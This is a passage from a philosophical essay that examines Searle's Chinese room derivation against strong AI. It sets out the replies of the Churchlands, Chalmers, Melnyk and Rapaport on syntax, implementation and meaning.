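Supporters of strong AI could instead say that the room does understand Chinese, however little it seems to, just as the dark room does contain electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands call this response reasonable but don't believe it. Yet if the man runs the right program and nothing in the room understands Chinese, the room has syntax without semantics, and this one case shows that syntax is not sufficient. By agreeing with Searle about the room, the Churchlands therefore seem to concede the axiom that they say he cannot know. The most charitable reading is that they are only giving their opinion. They doubt on other grounds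 that symbol manipulation produces understanding, and they deny that imagining the room could turn those doubts into knowledge. A researcher in classical AI need not share their opinion, and they say Searle has failed to refute that researcher.

One can accept the charge of begging the question and still keep Axiom 3. Tim Crane cited the luminous room in *The Mechanical Mind* and agreed that Searle simply denies the central thesis of AI, but he thought the denial was correct. One of the derivation's harshest critics, Hauser (1997), doesn't dispute Axiom 3 in *Searle's Chinese Box* and looks for the error in Axiom 1 and in the steps of the argument. The Churchlands' complaint is therefore only one way of resisting Searle, and those who make it don't agree on whether the axiom is true.

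The luminous room parody does not address Searle's other defence of Axiom 3, that it is true by definition. But Maxwell's critic could have offered the same defence. In the 1860s "force" meant a push or a pull and "luminance" meant brightness, and neither word's definition would have mentioned the other word. Light was electromagnetic even though the words differed in meaning. Searle can respond that he defines formal elements as having no intrinsic meaning, which goes beyond a difference between two definitions. The dispute is then about whether a running program contains only elements that fit his definition.

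### Light, and how light looks

Paul Churchland used the example of light against Searle again in a 1994 review of Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) in the London Review of Books. Searle had argued in the book that pain cannot be nothing but patterns of neuron firings, because a description of the firings would leave out what pain is like for the person who has it. Churchland thought this argument assumed the difference it was supposed to prove. Light, too, had seemed utterly unlike electric and magnetic fields oscillating a million billion times a second. He held that the answer would depend on whether neuroscientists found counterparts in the brain for all the properties of mental states.

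A reader, William Dowling of Rutgers University, objected that physics explains heat but not the *sensation* of heat, which was Searle's subject. Churchland had tried to answer this objection in advance in the review. He pointed out that the theory of heat also omits the effects of temperature on Peru's national product, yet nobody infers that the Peruvian economy is non-physical. Explaining sensations also requires a theory of the brain, which scientists had only recently begun to construct.

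The word "luminance" is ambiguous in this exchange. If it refers to a physical property of light, the parody's third axiom is false, as the Churchlands need it to be. If it refers to how light looks to someone, Maxwell's theory does not explain it, and whether the axiom is false depends on unfinished work in neuroscience. Searle's "semantics" is closer to how light looks than to its frequency, because he thinks of meaning in first-person terms.

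The 1994 dispute, however, was about whether mental states could be physical states of the brain, not about programs. Even if Churchland is right that pain is a pattern of neural activity, it does not follow that a machine running a program that describes that activity is in pain.

### Why the Churchlands doubt classical AI

The Churchlands base their own doubts about classical AI on its record and on the anatomy of the brain. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs lacked the huge store of unspoken background knowledge that people draw on. Most researchers then dismissed this as impatience with a young field. By the late 1970s, however, faster machines and larger memories were bringing smaller gains. Programs that simulated visual recognition took far longer than real visual systems, even though signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain.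 Realistic performance also required enormous stores of knowledge, and the larger the store, the harder it was for a program to find the relevant part in time.

The brain does these things quickly, and the Churchlands attribute this to its architecture. The retina sends almost a million separate signals at once, while a desktop computer of the time handled 8, 16 or 32. Neurons vary their firing rate continuously instead of switching between two states. Many groups of neurons also receive signals back from the groups they send signals to, so the brain's activity depends on its own earlier activity as well as on what reaches the senses.

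Model neural networks copy some of these features. In the simplest version, a layer of input units passes a pattern of activity along weighted connections to a hidden layer, whose units add up what they receive and pass a new pattern to an output layer. The weights determine which function the network computes. Nobody has to write rules for the function, because a training procedure can use examples to adjust the weights until the outputs are correct. Such a network can learn to manipulate symbols, but the Churchlands stress that this is not its basic way of working. They conclude that Searle's argument, which is about machines that follow rules for manipulating symbols, would not count against networks even if it were sound.

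The Churchlands also dispute Conclusion 2. They presume that Searle requires only the relevant causal powers of brains, since requiring all of them would be like requiring an artificial flying machine to lay eggs. They think only experiments can identify which powers are relevant. They cite Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, who with his colleagues built silicon chips modeled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips contain no neurochemicals, yet they respond in real time to real light and sound, with outputs strikingly similar to those of the organs. The Churchlands take the artificial retina as evidence that at least some of the brain's work does not need the brain's chemistry, though they do not claim that it sees anything.

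Searle could accept this. He had said that other materials might produce thought, and Mead's chips do not merely run a program that describes a retina. So his argument does not apply to the hardware the Churchlands favour most.

### The Chinese gym

Searle did not accept that neural networks in general lie outside his argument. He imagined a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of a node or a connection in a network. With suitable adjustments, the hall gives correct answers to Chinese questions, but Searle saw no way for the hall as a whole to learn what the words mean.

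The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Churchlands proposed replacing the lone man with many people working in parallel, and presents the gym as Searle's counter. But in their own article, the Churchlands attribute the scene to Searle and criticise it. Similar scenes appeared earlier. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another and discover the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of neurons firing in a brain.

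The Churchlands reply that it doesn't matter whether any of the men understands Chinese, since none of their own neurons understands English. They also calculate how large the gym would have to be. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than 10^3 connections on average, so a simulation with a person for every neuron and a child running along every connection would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did build such a system and copied all the pathways faithfully, they say, the default assumption should be that it would think, though they admit there is no guarantee.

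Others have drawn opposite conclusions from the same scene. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked who could say that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would not be conscious, and thought the system would know Chinese. The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a version the size of India and found it very implausible that any understanding existed apart from the people doing the work. Since intelligent people disagree so completely about the gym, intuitions about it are poor evidence for either side.

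Searle also argues, independently of the gym, that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, and in 1990 researchers usually ran their networks on ordinary serial computers. The man in the room is therefore computationally equivalent to a network. If he does not understand Chinese solely by doing the computations, neither does the network. Searle allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, as whole brains do, but he says this would have nothing to do with computation.

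The machines are equivalent in which functions they can compute, given enough time and memory, but they may compute them in different ways. Supporters of strong AI claimed that whatever runs the right program has a mind, not that everything with the right outputs does, and two quite different programs can compute the same function. Some of Searle's critics use this difference to defend networks. In 1991 the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with him that Schank's program did not understand restaurants, but thought that understanding might require a finer-grained organisation, at the level of a neural network.

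The philosopher Jack Copeland found a more damaging problem in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993). He first objects that what is true of the players need not be true of the whole gym. To illustrate the same error in the original Chinese room argument, he notes that a company may well sell pyjamas to Korea even though its cleaner never has. He then turns Searle's own principle against him. If a simulation may lack the powers of the thing simulated, as Searle insists, then a power missing from the simulation may still be present in the thing simulated. A simulated storm cannot wet anyone, but a real storm can. Yet Searle concludes that the network does not understand Chinese because the man, who only simulates it, does not.

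Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computational process is that process, so if the simulation lacks understanding, the original lacks it too. But he does not believe that people with pockets full of coloured tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10^15 connections. If we stipulate that they do, he replies that their world would be so unlike ours that he has no firm intuitions about what would happen in it.

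The exception matters more now than it did in 1993, because today's large neural networks run as programs on digital chips, and another digital machine can reproduce their steps exactly. Searle can then say that such a network is formal in the sense of Axiom 1. Its rules are about numbers and weights instead of Chinese characters, but the chip still applies them without regard to meaning. His derivation is aimed at classical AI and equally at the belief that such a network understands *because* of its computation, so the dispute is again about Axiom 3. The Churchlands' exemption for networks holds only for those that, like Mead's chips, depend on their physical construction.

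*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) treats the existence and properties of neural networks as empirical evidence that Searle's argument is invalid. The networks' success bears out the Churchlands' engineering judgement, since fluent conversation came from training networks and not from writing out rules like Schank's. It is weaker evidence against Searle's derivation, because he had granted from the start that a program could converse perfectly. A critic would need to show that the networks' states have meaning, and the Churchlands thought that science first had to learn how meaning works in the brain.

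## The position that a running program is more than syntax

The Churchlands attacked Axiom 3. Other critics think the derivation goes wrong at Axiom 1, which looks like a harmless definition. They agree that a program is formal if "program" means a text or an abstract set of rules. But strong AI is a thesis about machines that *run* the right program, and such a machine is a physical object whose parts act on one another. If Axiom 1 is true only of programs in the first sense, the derivation does not apply to strong AI.

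### On the shelf and in the machine

Dennett makes the point with a program lying unused on a shelf. It is a mere sequence of symbols and cannot cause anything, even the addition of 2 and 2, so nobody should be surprised that it does not understand stories. Dennett suspects that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse this trivial truth with the much more doubtful claim that no running program could produce understanding. He assumes that Searle does not confuse the two.

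Dennett thinks that programming a machine means reorganising how its later states depend on its earlier ones, and that this could be just what gives something a mind. He also points out that two machines running the same program can have different powers. If one is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs a million times slower than the other, both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may therefore call only the fast one a mind.

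The position that a running program is more than syntax helps Searle as well as his critics, because the extra power comes from the hardware. Dennett tries to avoid this difficulty by saying that the "right program" must run fast enough to deal with its inputs as they arrive. He concedes that perhaps only organic tissue is that fast, and does not think this would refute strong AI. Searle, however, was attacking the view that any hardware running the right program would have a mind, even if it were made of beer cans.

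The best-known version of the objection is a parody. The philosopher David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, posted it to an online discussion group in July 1990, in a thread called "No more Chinese rooms, please?" Chalmers (1990) offered an argument that runs roughly as follows:

- Recipes are entirely syntactic.
- Cakes are crumbly.
- Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
- So implementing the right recipe is not sufficient for producing a cake.

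Chalmers thinks that Searle's argument moves illegitimately from a premise about programs to a conclusion about implementing them. He compares it to arguing that implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. That conclusion is false, and it doesn't follow because the first premise is about recipes, not about implementing them. Similarly, a program is syntactic, but an implemented program is a physical system. A compiler or interpreter gets from one to the other, as a cook gets from a recipe to a cake.

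The parody shows that a thing can have properties that its formal specification lacks, but it doesn't show that having a mind is such a property. Cakes also differ from programs in a way that favours Searle. A recipe names its ingredients, so following the steps with sand doesn't implement it, and everything that does implement it contains flour or whatever else makes cakes crumble. A program names no ingredients, and strong AI depends on this, because it says that *every* system running the right program has a mind. Chalmers puts the thesis this way in his post: there is a program such that any physical system that implements it is intelligent. One unintelligent implementation of each program would be enough to refute it.

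Searle can therefore answer that he was talking about running programs all along. The man in the room carries out the program, and Searle concludes in the Scientific American article that "merely running the computer program is not enough to guarantee cognition." His later point, that machines running the same program need share only the form of their steps, makes a better first axiom.

Hauser would reject even this repaired axiom. Two printings of "Ed ate" may differ in physical shape, but they are the same sentence because they have the same syntax. Similarly, the instructions stored on a disk and the operations of a machine carrying them out are two instances of one program, so they have the same syntax. The idle copy and the running one must therefore differ in something other than syntax, which Hauser calls dynamism. Since only running programs are candidates for thinking, the property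 that matters to strong AI is partly non-syntactic, and Axiom 1 is false of it.

Hauser accepts that this undermines the argument of some supporters of AI that digital computers can think because thinking is a kind of computation and a universal Turing machine can compute anything computable. Turing claimed universality only "considerations of speed apart," so the argument fails if time matters to thinking.

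Hauser's point about disks is correct, but it is not enough by itself to refute Axiom 1. The man in the room also works through the rules in real time, so if he fails to understand Chinese, it isn't because nothing is happening. A critic of Axiom 1 has to explain what running a program adds besides activity, and that requires an account of what running a program is.

### Implementation, step by step

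In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) briefly explains that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Chalmers (1996) works out the details and difficulties in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an idealised machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Some automata also produce outputs.

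A very small program keeps track of parity, meaning whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. An input of 1 flips its state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Present state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

To test whether an object implements this machine, one first looks for a mapping that assigns the object's physical states to the formal states and the things that happen to it to the formal inputs. For a lamp with a push-button, "off" can count as Even and "on" as Odd. If time is divided into seconds, a press during a second can count as 1 and no press as 0.

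One then checks each line of the table. When the lamp is in a state that maps onto Even, an input that maps onto 1 must reliably cause it to enter a state that maps onto Odd, and so on for the other lines. An ordinary lamp meets these conditions, because pressing the button turns it on if it is off and off if it is on, and without a press it stays as it is.

The third requirement matters most. Every line of the table must hold, including lines that a particular run never uses. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. The lamp starts off, then goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on again, which is correct, since there have been three 1s. Nobody leaves the lamp alone while it is off, so this run never uses the first line of the table. Now imagine a second lamp with a fault that would make it switch itself on after a second if someone left it off. Given the same four inputs, it goes through exactly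 the same states, but it does not implement the parity machine, because the first line is false of it. Philosophers call such facts about what would have happened counterfactual, and Chalmers holds that they are part of what it is to run a program.

On this account a running program has causal structure by definition. Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of the account, saying that computations "are specified syntactically, not semantically." If their implementations also share some content, he thinks that should be a discovery about them and not part of the definition.

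### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle had by then begun to doubt that there is any fact about which programs an object runs. In his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he claimed that on the standard definition of computation the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He argued that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match WordStar's formal structure, and that if the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

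Hilary Putnam, by then a critic of the functionalism he had founded, had argued for a similar conclusion in more detail in 1988. An automaton that starts in state A and switches between A and B every minute goes through the sequence ABABABA in seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can group its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A and its states during the others as B. The rock then goes through the same sequence. With a suitable choice of groupings, any ordinary object goes through the states of any such automaton. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

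The parity machine illustrates Chalmers's objection to this. Suppose the wall warms in the sun, passing through five states that never recur, and a tap on the wall counts as 1 and no tap as 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, we can label the five states Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, so that the wall's history matches the machine's. If the third input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in Odd, but the wall would still have warmed into its fourth state, which we labelled Even. The wall matches only one run of the machine, and only because we chose the labels after that run was over.

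Searle's wall fails to implement a program for the same reason, since its molecules would almost certainly not have gone through the right states if a typist had pressed different keys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block and John Haugeland among the critics who reply that a wall lacks the counterfactual behaviour of a computer. It also reports that Georges Rey endorsed Chalmers's reply and added that a property need not depend on an observer just because physics has no term for it.

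A definition of implementation that excludes walls may still admit other things that ought to be excluded. Suppose somebody cuts a long notch in a stick for every 1 and a short notch for every 0. Call the notch patterns with an even number of long notches Even and the rest Odd. Every line of the parity table then holds, including for inputs that could have been recorded but weren't, because adding a long notch always moves the stick from one group to the other and adding a short notch never does. Yet the stick only keeps a record, and whoever defined the groups sorted odd from even.

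Chalmers found this problem himself when he proved that any system with a memory for its inputs, and a dial that stays where it is set, implements every finite-state automaton with the same input–output behaviour. For example, a device that always prints 0 would, if it had such a memory and dial, implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints 0 regardless. He calls this result counterintuitive and says that "we are stuck with it."

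His remedy is to treat a machine's state as a combination of parts rather than a single unstructured item. A real computer's state has many parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the overall state is a list of components, and a separate rule specifies how each component depends on the others. To implement one, an object must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify, whatever combination of states they are in.

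An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 overall states. To implement the automaton, a physical system must go from each of these states to the correct successor out of 10^1000 candidates. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary assignment of physical states would meet all these requirements at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

Even so, Chalmers admits that his definition allows some bogus implementations in principle. In one, every component stores a complete record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. It could not exist in our universe for long, but Chalmers thinks a perfect definition would exclude it, and he does not claim to have one. He also suspects that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer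 with virtual memory keeps moving its data around. These flaws in the definition do not support Searle's claim that his wall is running a program.

### Why should unused lines of the table matter?

Another objection is that a mind may not need the counterfactual behaviour that walls lack. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of any automaton, meaning the series of states the automaton goes through on one particular run. This is weaker than Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton, which Bishop does not defend. If going through the series were enough for a conscious experience, every open system would have that experience.

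Chalmers credits Tim Maudlin with a related worry. Suppose part of a machine is idle during some run, and someone blocks a connection that would have mattered only if the input had been different. Everything that actually happens stays the same, but the machine no longer implements the original program. Maudlin suggested that the blockage could not have ended a conscious experience. Chalmers replied that the question needs "an in-depth treatment in its own right" and didn't attempt one there.

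The worry is serious for consciousness, which seems to depend on what is happening now, but less serious for understanding. Someone who has memorized the Chinese for "no, he did not eat it" may produce it at the right moment, but we deny that he understands Chinese because he could not have answered the next question, or the same question about a different story. What a person would have said is part of the evidence for understanding and perhaps part of understanding itself. Since Axiom 2 concerns contents, not consciousness, a defender of strong AI can reasonably appeal to the program's unused lines in reply to the derivation. Searle would not readily accept this distinction between understanding and consciousness, because he ties meaning closely to consciousness.

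### Does computation need an observer?

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall example. Among the features that others had proposed for this purpose, he mentioned causal relations among program states, which is Chalmers's remedy. He said that such restrictions would not solve the deeper problem, which is that syntax is not a physical feature like mass. In his view, something counts as a symbol, a 0 or a step in a program only because someone treats it as one.

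Searle compares computers with chairs. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would function as chairs only for people who used them or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might discover a pattern of events in the brain that matches the text editor vi, but whether the brain was running vi would also depend on us.

This addition to Searle's original argument has an odd consequence for the Chinese room. Searle holds that a person who consciously follows a rule really does run a program, because the rule helps to explain what the person does. So the man in the room really runs his program, while the electronic computer he replaces runs it only relative to its users.

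An example that Searle cites from Block helps to show how much depends on the observer. In Block's circuits, 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two binary digits, and Block remarks that this assignment is only conventional. A component might put out 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts and otherwise put out 4. If 7 volts means 1, the component computes "and," because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 4 volts means 1, the same component computes "or," and nothing inside it favours one description over the other.

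The philosopher John Preston defends a conclusion of this kind, although he finds Searle's argument for it problematic. He holds that devices are digital computers because someone has labelled their internal states. In his view, they literally compute, but the computing is not intrinsic to them.

Chalmers can accept much of this. He agrees that every system implements some trivial automaton, that most implement several, and that an observer may choose which to talk about. But he holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, because his definition requires only that a mapping exist, not that anyone specify it. The voltage example supports him. Deciding that 4 volts means 1 changes what we call the function, but not how the component's output depends on its inputs. If strong AI is a claim about that pattern of dependence, the labels don't matter to it.

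Bishop and Nasuto's 2026 version of the observer argument also relies on choices made before the labels are assigned, such as where the system ends. A defender of Chalmers can answer that different choices pick out different patterns, each of which either exists or doesn't. On this view, there may be a great many patterns. Chalmers accepts one consequence, that a single computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs at once would probably have two minds. Oron Shagrir thinks that cases where one system implements several automata at once undermine the thesis that computation is sufficient for mind.

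Even if Searle were right that running a program depends on an observer's description, his claim would give him a different argument instead of saving the derivation. Whether a person has a mind does not depend on whether anyone describes them as having one. So if running a program does depend on such a description, a mind cannot consist in running a program, and this conclusion does not require Axiom 3.

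### Melnyk on what a program is

Chalmers and Searle agree that running a program depends only on what goes on in the system itself. Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, questions that assumption. He still thinks the derivation is a better argument than the Chinese room, and he finds Axiom 3 very plausible. His reasons are that one could learn every rule of Russian grammar without knowing what a single word means, or even that Russian is a language, and that logicians can reinterpret a formal calculus without changing its rules.

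Melnyk then reconstructs the account of running a program on which Axiom 1 depends. It requires the program's states to match some of the machine's states one to one, and the transitions between them, both actual and counterfactual, to correspond as well. This is close to Chalmers's definition, but Melnyk draws the opposite conclusion. If running a program involves nothing more, then programming a machine only relates its internal states to one another by rules, which amounts to giving them a syntax. So Axiom 1 is true of running programs, and the derivation probably succeeds.

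He avoids the problem with a richer account of what it takes to run a program. On this account, some of the machine's input states might also need the right causal connections to things outside it. One might have to depend, by a law of nature, on the presence of red objects, and another on the presence of round ones. Two machines with the same internal pattern could then differ in whether they run the program. Programming would involve relations between symbols and things that are not symbols, and Axiom 3, as Searle supports it, does not cover those relations.

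Melnyk needs to show only that Searle has assumed one account of what a program is, without defending it, when another is available. He doesn't need to show that his own account is better. He says the ordinary idea of a program, a set of simple rules that gets some task done, is vague enough to allow either. He adds that we might take the claim that a wall is running WordStar more seriously if the wall were connected to a keyboard and a printer, which suggests that we already expect a running program to have some connection with the world.

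He also denies that Turing supports Searle. The machines in Turing's 1936 paper print numerals that stand for numbers, and a machine that plays the imitation game has to produce English sentences. Chalmers reads the 1936 paper the other way, saying that Turing defined his machines purely by their mechanism. He points out that a machine with a randomly chosen table is still a Turing machine, although its symbols have no sensible interpretation. Chalmers's reading seems more natural for the theory of computation, because we say that a new laptop is running a program as soon as it goes through the right steps, even if it isn't connected to anything.

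Melnyk has shown that "program" can have a meaning on which Axiom 1 is false. But a defender of strong AI who adopts that meaning still holds that a mind requires both the right software and the right connections to the world, and merely counts the connections as part of running the software. Searle said about robots in 1980 that anyone who requires causal links to the world has already conceded that symbol manipulation is not enough. Melnyk's redefinition lets the defender avoid stating that concession, but the defender has still given up the original meaning of the slogan that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware.

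### A pattern of causes in any material

Chalmers can answer Searle without redefining programs. Searle's dilemma is that syntax is either an abstract pattern without causal powers or the physics of some particular machine. Chalmers can say that this leaves out a third possibility, which he calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. The lamp with the push-button has such a pattern. The pattern is causal rather than abstract, because pressing the button causes the lamp to change. It also doesn't depend on the lamp's material, because a water valve that opens and closes on alternate pulls of a chain has the same pattern.

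Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives any change that preserves this pattern. Most properties are not organizational invariants. If we replaced the parts of a stomach one by one with pieces of metal that interact in the same way, digestion would stop, because no food would be broken down. Chalmers can therefore agree with Searle that a simulated stomach digests nothing and still hold that a simulated mind may be a mind, if having a mind is an organizational invariant.

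Chalmers argues for this in two parts. He agrees with functionalists that beliefs, learning and perception are defined by their causal roles, so whatever preserves the roles preserves the states. For conscious experience he uses a thought experiment. Suppose that replacing neurons with silicon chips that do the same job would change a person's experience, say from red to blue. If the neurons were replaced gradually, two versions of the person along the way would differ in less than a tenth of the brain and yet have different experiences. If both versions of the differing circuit were then installed in one head, flipping a switch between them would turn red into blue and back, but the person could not notice, because the pattern of interaction among the brain's parts would stay the same. Chalmers thinks this absurd, and concludes that experience depends on the pattern.

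Searle replies to the proposal as a whole that the implemented program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium that implements it. When we explain what a computer does by saying that it is running the text editor vi, we identify a pattern and know that *something* is responsible for it. He compares this with explaining why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. He contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because a carburettor must have a certain physical effect, whereas a computer need only be something to which 0s and 1s can be assigned.

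On Chalmers's definition, the contrast with carburettors is less sharp. A parity device also has to do something, since it must change state when it gets a 1 and stay in the same state when it gets a 0. The lamp has no powers beyond those of its springs and wires, but a carburettor has none beyond those of its metal, and we don't conclude that being a carburettor explains nothing. So the dilemma does seem to leave a third option, though it is less clear what follows from it. In 1996 Chalmers himself called the idea that minds arise from causal organisation "not implausible" but not obvious either.

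Axiom 1 is true of running programs if "formal" means only that we can say what it takes to run one without mentioning the meaning of any symbol or the material of any machine, but false if "formal" means lacking causal powers. On the first reading, the derivation works only if Axiom 3 covers causal organisation as well as the shapes of symbols. Searle's claim that Axiom 3 is true by definition doesn't establish this broader version, because he defined formal elements as having no intrinsic meaning, and nobody has defined patterns of causes that way. He would have to return to the Chinese room, and Chalmers replies to that argument that the marks on the paper form one causal system and the man's brain another, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about the system of marks.

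Chalmers's third way also has an exception that matters for an argument about semantics. He does not count knowledge as an organizational invariant, or beliefs whose content depends partly on a person's surroundings. A system moved into a world where its beliefs are false no longer knows what it knew before, although nothing inside it has changed. The causal pattern contributes as much to such states as the brain does, and the environment supplies the rest. If thinking about Vienna requires some connection with Vienna, a machine could have the right organization and still not be thinking about Vienna.

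## The position that meaning lies in relations among symbols

On Chalmers's view, a thought about Vienna depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Other philosophers think understanding does not depend on surroundings, because a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols in the same system. Programs relate symbols to one another, so if these philosophers are right, Axiom 3 is false.

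### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

William Rapaport developed the most explicit version of this view. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), he argued that understanding a natural language requires semantics, but of a kind that is itself mere symbol manipulation. In *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), he restates Searle's premises almost unchanged and rejects the third. He agrees that syntax and semantics are different, but holds that syntax can suffice for semantics.

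Rapaport takes his definitions from the philosopher Charles Morris, who wrote in 1938 that syntax concerns the relations of signs to one another and semantics concerns their relations to other things. The toy calculus of *o*'s and *x*'s illustrates how Rapaport uses this distinction. The strings of the calculus form one set and the numbers another. The relation between *oo* and the number two crosses from one set to the other, so it is semantic. Combining the strings and the numbers into a single set leaves this relation unchanged, but it now holds between two members of the same set, so by Morris's definition it becomes syntactic.

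Rapaport (2018), in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, states that if SYN is the set of signs and SEM the set of their meanings, then the relations within the union, SYN ∪ SEM, include all those among signs, among meanings, and between signs and their meanings.

Putting signs and their meanings into one set does not show that a computer has the meanings. The word "Vienna" and the city of Vienna can also be put into one set, but that does not make the city part of a computer. The argument also needs the claim that, in a mind, signs and their meanings are the same kind of thing.

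Rapaport argues for this position by describing how someone learns the word "tree". A teacher points at a tree and says, "This is called a tree." Light from the tree produces one pattern of firing neurons in the learner's brain, and the sound of the word produces another. The learner connects these two patterns, since neither the tree nor the sound is in the learner's head. This connection is a relation among markers inside a single system. A computer can do the same. Rapaport's example is Cassie, a simulated thinker that he and his colleagues built with SNePS, a program that stores beliefs as a network of linked nodes. Cassie builds some nodes in response to sentences and others in response to pictures, and can link the two.

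Rapaport adds a small experiment to show that we are aware only of inner representations. If you look at a small light about ten feet away with one eye and then the other, the two images differ slightly in position, and by crossing your eyes you can see both at once. Since there is only one light, he concludes that what you see directly is something inside you. He expects a "legion" of readers to disagree, and many philosophers would say that a person with crossed eyes sees one light twice.

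He also applies the argument to the Chinese room. Suppose the man lacks a connection between a squiggle and hamburgers. We could supply it by passing him a hamburger labelled with the squiggle. But then the hamburger is in the room with the squiggle, so the connection between them is internal to the room.

Searle considered a similar proposal in 1980, to connect the room to the world through cameras and other sensors, and he rejected it because the sensors would only deliver more symbols. Rapaport agrees that they would deliver only more symbols. He draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks that people get nothing else either:

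- People understand language.
- All that a person has to work with is markers inside the head and the relations among them.
- So markers and their relations are enough for understanding.

The argument depends on what "all that a person has to work with" means. It may mean that people cannot step outside their heads to compare a thought with the thing it is about. That is plausible, but a process can depend on something to which the person has no access, as digestion depends on enzymes. So the causes of a person's neural activity may still contribute to its meaning. Or the phrase may mean that only markers and their relations matter to meaning, but then the argument is circular.

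An anonymous reviewer raised a similar worry with Rapaport. A word may get its meaning from a connection to an inner representation only because that representation is already related to something outside the mind, so the account would still depend on the outside link. Rapaport replies that such links exist but we can ignore them when we explain how a thinker uses its markers. He cites Jerry Fodor's "methodological solipsism", the policy of explaining a mind's workings without reference to anything beyond it. In 1988 he had already allowed that a causal link to the world contributes to "a certain kind of nonsyntactic semantics", though not to the kind he thought necessary for understanding language.

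This is a considerable concession. Rapaport does not claim that relations among symbols are enough for every kind of semantics, and Searle could reply that his argument was about the remaining kind.

### Where the explanations stop

On Rapaport's account, we understand one domain by relating it to another that we already understand. A student may understand a page of algebra by relating it to quantities. But this leaves open how the student understands quantities. If understanding a domain always required a further domain that was already understood, nobody would ever understand anything.

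Rapaport answers that the chain stops at a domain that we understand in terms of itself. We understand a domain in this way when we are practised at handling its markers according to its rules. His main example is a system of formal logic, which we can understand by learning what its rules allow us to prove. A chess player can likewise understand the knight perfectly by knowing how it moves and what it threatens, without thinking of cavalry. The chain might also run in a circle, with each domain understood through the next, but Rapaport would then treat the whole circle as one large domain.

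He thinks that people understand the symbols of their own thought in the same way. *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport 2007) gives two examples from his own life. He once saw a SNePS network, built by Japanese researchers, whose nodes were labelled in Japanese. He couldn't understand it and felt like Searle in the room, but he came to think that he would begin to make sense of such networks if he saw many more of them. Nobody taught him the rules for Library of Congress catalogue numbers either, but by using the numbers to find books he learned that the first letter gives the subject, a later letter is usually the author's initial, and the last figure is usually the year.

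The catalogue example shows how someone can work out a code through use, but Rapaport already knew about authors, years and subjects, so he was not understanding a domain in terms of itself. Chess and logic are better examples of that, and they also show why Searle was not persuaded. Nothing in chess depends on what a knight stands for, so it is easy to believe there is nothing to understand beyond the moves. "Hamburger" seems different, because the word refers to something that is not a word. Searle had also stipulated that the man in the room becomes as skilled with his symbols as anyone could wish. Rapaport thinks understanding lies in this skill, provided the network of symbols is large enough, and he attributes it to the whole system, not just the man. Searle thinks the man's case shows that understanding does not lie in this skill.

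### Helen Keller at the well

Rapaport's most striking example is a real person, Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing through an illness at nineteen months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand, and Keller learned to imitate the movements. She wrote later that she had not known that words existed and had been "making my fingers go in monkey-like imitation". Rapaport calls this a wonderful description of pure syntax.

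By 1 April Keller had learned 25 nouns and 4 verbs, yet two days later Sullivan wrote that Keller had no idea what the spelling meant. Keller kept confusing "mug" with "milk". On 5 April, Sullivan took her to the well house and pumped cold water over one of her hands while spelling "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller wrote that she then knew that the word meant the "wonderful cool something" flowing over her hand, and that everything has a name.

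In Rapaport's account, water and the spelled word each reached Keller's mind only as neural activity, both through touch. Before the well house, both belonged to an undivided mass of experiences. Afterwards she could sort her inner representations into names and things named, and connect the two groups. They still formed a single system of markers, but the representations of things now supplied the meanings of the names. Rapaport concludes that she had been in a kind of Chinese room and had escaped from it through syntax alone.

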